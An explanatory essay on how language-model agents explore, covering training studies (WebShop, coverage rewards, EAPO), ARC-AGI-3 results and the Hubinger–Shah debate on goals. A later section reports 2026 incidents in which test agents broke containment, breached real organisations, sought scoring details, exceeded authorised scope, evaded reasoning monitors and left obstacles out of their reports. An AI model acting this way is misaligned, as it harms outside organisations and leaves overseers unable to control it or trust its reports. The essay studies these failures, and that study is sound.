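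The agent also starts with a great deal of general knowledge. It knows what online shops and file systems are usually like, which spares it thousands of trials, but it may act on an assumption about a particular shop that one click would have disproved. Much of its exploration happens within an episode. For example, when it opens a file, the contents stay in its context, the text it reads before choosing the next action. Its actions also differ enormously in how much harm they can do, even when the commands are about the same length, as with displaying a file and deleting it.

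### Agents that hardly look around

WebShop is a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, used it to count how often trained agents look beyond the page in front of them. They treated three actions as exploratory: turning to the next page of results, going back, and returning to the home page. All the agents used the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and differed only in their training:

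| Training | Actions per task | Exploratory share |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 3.33 | 0.00% |
| ETO: then reinforcement learning on whole attempts | 4.32 | 0.35% |
| IPR: then reinforcement learning on single steps | 4.39 | 0.11% |
| STeCa: also corrections from a stronger model | 4.87 | 1.04% |

Even the STeCa agent took only about one exploratory action in every 20 shopping trips, and the IPR agent took about one in every 200. These figures leave out some exploration, because Guan and colleagues class searching and opening a product page as work on the task, though both also reveal information. But an agent that never turns to the second page of results can't find out whether a better product is on it.

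Guan and colleagues give two causes for the agents' lack of exploration. First, the human demonstrations also contain almost no exploration (0.10% of actions), because they show the direct path to a product and leave out the looking around. Second, reinforcement learning can't make up for this. If an agent explores on one trip in 200, a batch of eight attempts has only about a 4% chance of including any exploration, so training rarely has any to reward.

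Their remedy, SAFARI, starts with different demonstrations. GPT-4o, a stronger model, does the tasks while keeping its history as a tree, with notes on the branches it has tried and the option of returning to an earlier one. From several attempts at each task, the program picks the one with the highest

task reward − γ × number of steps,

where γ is a small penalty, and keeps it only if it fully succeeded. The smaller model learns to imitate these attempts. In the next stage, the program takes a situation from one of them and compares GPT-4o's action with the one the smaller model would choose. It plays the task to the end several times from each, and trains the smaller model to prefer the action with the better average result. The model can thus learn when to look further and when to buy. These playouts come from a policy trained never to go back, so they may undervalue a look at the next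 page that ought to end with a return to an earlier product.

Both stages mattered. On WebShop, where the reward runs from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.63 after imitation alone and 0.72 after both stages. With the usual demonstrations in the first stage, it reached only 0.66. IPR, the best of the earlier methods, reached 0.70. Guan and colleagues also sorted the tasks by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Tasks | IPR reward | SAFARI reward | IPR actions | SAFARI actions |
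|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 3.97 | 4.95 |
| Medium | 74 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 4.06 | 5.41 |
| Hard | 44 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 4.18 | 6.20 |
| All | 198 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 4.05 | 5.40 |

They conclude that exploration helps most on hard tasks and slightly lowers scores on easy ones. This is plausible, but they defined difficulty by IPR's score, so IPR gets full marks on the easy tasks by definition. Any rival with different strengths would appear to do worse on those tasks and better on the hard ones. Across all tasks, SAFARI gained 0.02 and took a third more actions. It also explored most on the tasks where it scored lowest, and on 26 of the 44 hard tasks it scored below 0.5 despite exploring a lot.

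### A reward for coverage

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured exploration separately from any task. For each simulated environment they drew up a list of checkpoints, such as places the agent can reach, important objects and things it can do with them. Exploration checkpoint coverage, or ECC, is the share that the agent discovers:

ECC = checkpoints found / all checkpoints.

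An agent that finds 12 out of 40 scores 30%. They put agents into three text environments (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) without a task, and told them to learn what they could in at most 100 actions. A second model, always an untrained Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks there with the help of what the explorer had found. The last column gives the change in its success rate, in percentage points, compared with starting without that help:

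| Explorer | Average coverage | Effect on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Ye and colleagues tested two models before and after training on tasks, and coverage fell in both. The trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring after 7 to 12 of its 100 allowed actions. Using nearly all the actions didn't guarantee high coverage either. In the laboratory, Llama 3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both took about 98 actions, but Llama found 34% of the checkpoints and Claude found 89%.

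Findings from all five small explorers made the second model slightly worse. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shallow or repetitive exploration, which fills the context with incomplete and irrelevant observations. The results fit this explanation only loosely. Qwen3-4B explored more widely than its task-trained version, yet its findings hurt the second model more, though differences of a point or two may be chance. In another test, ten exploratory actions were too few to help, even when the explorer had been trained with Ye and colleagues' own method.

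That training uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a common method for language models. The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt gets the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes the attempts with positive scores more likely. For ordinary tasks the reward is success. For exploration it is ECC, so four attempts that cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 40% get scores of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Ye and colleagues alternated the two kinds of training, with five task attempts for every exploration attempt. They then tested each model twice, once going straight to the task and once after exploring and writing a summary for itself. The figures are average success rates in per cent:

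| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, straight to the task | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, straight to the task | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 68.4 | 67.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration only | 39.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both, alternating | 70.9 | 73.1 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Only the models with exploration training benefited from exploring first. They also did better than task-trained models when they went straight to the task, which accounts for more than half of their total gain over task training. Their failed attempts suggest that they had learned to try something else when an action didn't work. In failed attempts, the agent trained only on tasks repeated actions at a rate of 63% and never recovered from an error, while the agent with exploration training had a repetition rate of 25% and recovered from errors 20% of the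 time.

The alternating method's performance also fell the least when Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what an action required and added distracting items in the household. But exploring first takes extra actions, which the success rates don't account for. The reward also depends on a list of things to find, so someone must already know the training environments well.

### Learning when to explore

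An agent that explores before every task will sometimes explore unnecessarily. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) wanted agents to explore only when they lack information they need. They first told agents to try alternatives whenever a situation looked unfamiliar. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone, this lowered the success rate in 8 of 12 combinations of model and training method. With LAMER, a method meant to teach agents to explore, the rate fell at all three model sizes, by 3.3 to 4.9 points.

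Their own method, exploration-aware policy optimization (EAPO), has the agent write down three things at each step: what it still needs to find out, a summary of what it has learned, and its next action. A separate learned model q estimates how useful a given plan e and memory m are for succeeding from state s. The exploration reward is

max{ q(e, m | s), γ² q(e, [m, s′] | s) },

where [m, s′] is the memory with the newly seen state s′ added. The discount γ² stands for the two steps it takes to see something new and make use of it.

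Suppose γ is 0.9, so γ² is 0.81, and q is a score between 0 and 1. If the current memory scores 0.5, a new observation raises the reward only if it brings the score above 0.62. If the current memory already scores 0.9, no observation can raise the reward, because even a perfect score would count for only 0.81. The agent therefore has a reason to stop exploring once it knows enough.

Before this stage, Hua and colleagues teach the agent to undo its actions. Given a state and the one before it, a stronger model proposes an action that returns to the earlier state, and the agent learns from the proposals that work. Being able to go back makes exploring more valuable. Suppose a shopping agent has found a product worth 0.7, and the next page has a 30% chance of containing one worth 1.0 but otherwise has only products worth 0.4. If the agent can return, the expected value of looking is 0.3 × 1.0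 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, so it should look. If it can't, the expected value is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so it should buy the product it has found.

EAPO also changes which actions GRPO compares. An agent may open a menu to see what it contains, go back, and then press the right button. Opening the menu earns less than pressing the button, so comparing the two directly would teach the agent to stop opening menus. EAPO compares actions only if the agent took them in the same state and had visited that state the same number of times before. When Hua and colleagues removed this restriction, exploration and success both rose at first and then collapsed.

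They report these success rates in per cent, where OSWorld is a set of tasks on a desktop computer:

| Test | EAPO, 8B model | Best other training method | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 76.0 | 61.3 | 56.1 |
| WebShop | 65.6 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| AndroidWorld | 82.1 | 61.8 | 73.4 |
| OSWorld | 64.3 | 55.6 | 62.9 |

The agents took at most ten more steps per task on average. The size of EAPO's lead is hard to judge because part of it could come from a weak baseline. Ordinary GRPO reached 46% on ALFWorld in this study, but Ye and colleagues got 94% from it with a model of similar size and 85% with a smaller one. Differences in the test conditions may explain the gap.

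Training agents to undo actions works for menus and web pages, but a sent email or a completed payment cannot be undone, and the method does not teach the agent to recognise such actions before taking them. None of the three training methods includes a separate penalty for harm. If "the stove can be switched on" were one of Ye and colleagues' checkpoints, an agent would earn the same credit for switching it on whether or not there was a towel on it.

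### Acting in unexplained environments

These studies mostly trained small models, which explored too little. Claude Opus 4.5 had much higher coverage, which suggests that the strongest models may not share this problem. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test of this, made up of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by acting what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of the games.

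ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from 3 September 2026, each with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it can remember. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

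GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The like-for-like increase is therefore from 7.8% to 62.7%, although many reports compare Sol's score with the 99.9%. Memory made a large difference for Sol too. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) retain reasoning and condense long histories. Memory probably helps partly because an agent that loses track of what it has worked out must explore the same things again.

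ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took with the median for people who completed the same level. With the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might need far more exploration than people even when they solved a game. Astra's notes show that it avoided this by writing down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and using them to plan several moves ahead.

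The best current agents can explore efficiently, at least in games like these. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules, no randomness and definite goals, so they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A wrong move only adds to the number of actions the player takes, so the score doesn't measure whether an agent would be more careful where mistakes could do harm, such as on a hospital's computer system.

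### Agents that acted on real systems

In 2026, several agents acted on systems they were not supposed to touch during training or testing. In the largest case, in July, agents in an OpenAI test of cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

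At the end of July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest breach dated back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

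For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its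 authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The company designed it for long professional assignments, so by then it must have started letting at least some of its strongest models use tools again.

OpenAI built a test for GPT-6 Astra modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about. The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite order in a simulation described by The Next Web in September. A pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack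 on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The tests differed in several ways, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, but together the results don't show that the problem is solved.

### Exploration, pressure to finish or faulty containment

The evidence that these cases are exploration gone wrong varies. The Hugging Face case fits that description best, if METR is right that the agents were looking for information about the scoring. They presumably wanted it to score better, which is what the value of information normally means. The agents chose to explore in this way within an episode, and adding less random variation in training wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

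The agent that consulted an outside chatbot was also looking for something it didn't have, but an agent looking only for a ready-made answer would have done the same. OpenAI's test of scope gives the model a task that it may be unable to complete by permitted means, so a model that goes out of bounds may just be trying to finish. The disclosed cause of Anthropic's incidents is how the tests were configured. An agent told to break into a target may do damage without trying to explore if it can reach a real organisation by mistake. The Institute's count of 19 actions doesn't show why the agents took them.

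Containment also failed in the Hugging Face case, where the agents were supposed to be isolated. Better isolation would limit the harm whatever the agents' motive, but the other remedies depend on the cause. Agents that break rules to learn how they are scored might stop if someone explained the scoring to them. Agents under pressure to finish need a way to report that a task is impossible, and a reason to use it. Neither change would help if a test directed a well-behaved agent to the wrong computer.

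These motives may also become harder to tell apart. Investigators rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to OpenAI's safety report on its November models, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of this reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Both November models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, although they performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

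### Exploring abilities and exploring objectives

An agent can explore to get better at pursuing its goal or to find out whether it has the right goal. Hubinger argued that a learned policy will by default explore only for the first reason, like a maze agent that searches for the green arrow and never checks whether it was meant to find the exit.

This follows from the value of information. If the agent is certain that the arrow is its goal, it will head for the arrow whatever such a test shows, so the test has no value to it. Exploration then widens the gap between what the agent can do and what its designers meant it to do. Hubinger considered this combination the most worrying, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets lost.

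Shah replied that uncertainty about the goal would give the agent the missing motive. Suppose that reaching the right place gives a reward of 1, and that finding out which place is right reduces the reward by 0.05. An agent that is 80% sure that the arrow is the right place expects 0.8 if it goes straight there and 0.95 if it checks first, so it checks. An agent that is 97% sure expects 0.97 without checking, so it goes straight there. On this view, the agent explores its objective as it would anything else, and it needn't explore at all if people can tell it what they want.

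Such an agent would be hard to build and check, and Hubinger pointed out that someone would also have to decide which goals it should consider possible and how likely each one is. In the example, an agent that is 97% sure when it should be 80% sure will skip a check whose benefits are four times its drawbacks, and language models are already overconfident about their own success. Hubinger suggested that an agent should be indifferent to having its goal changed and should also look for information that helps people correct it, but he did not say how to build one.

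Experiments on language-model agents provide little evidence about this, because the agents are nearly always told the goal. When Ye and colleagues rearranged the household, they tested whether the agent could still carry out a task it had no need to question. The *CoinRun* test, in which an agent ran past the coin to the far wall, is closer to Hubinger's case. ARC-AGI-3 does make the player work out the goal, but winning confirms that the player got it right, and a real agent with a slightly wrong goal gets no such signal from the world.

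The Hugging Face agents complicate Shah's reply. On METR's reading, they were uncertain about how they would be judged and went to great lengths to find out, so uncertainty about an objective did motivate exploration, and the exploration did harm. They wanted to know how the scorer worked, which may differ from what the people who wrote the test wanted. If an agent treats the scorer as defining its goal, reducing its uncertainty helps it score higher but leaves Hubinger's problem unsolved. Uncertainty about what people want could give an agent a reason to ask them, but it would still need limits on what it may do to find out.
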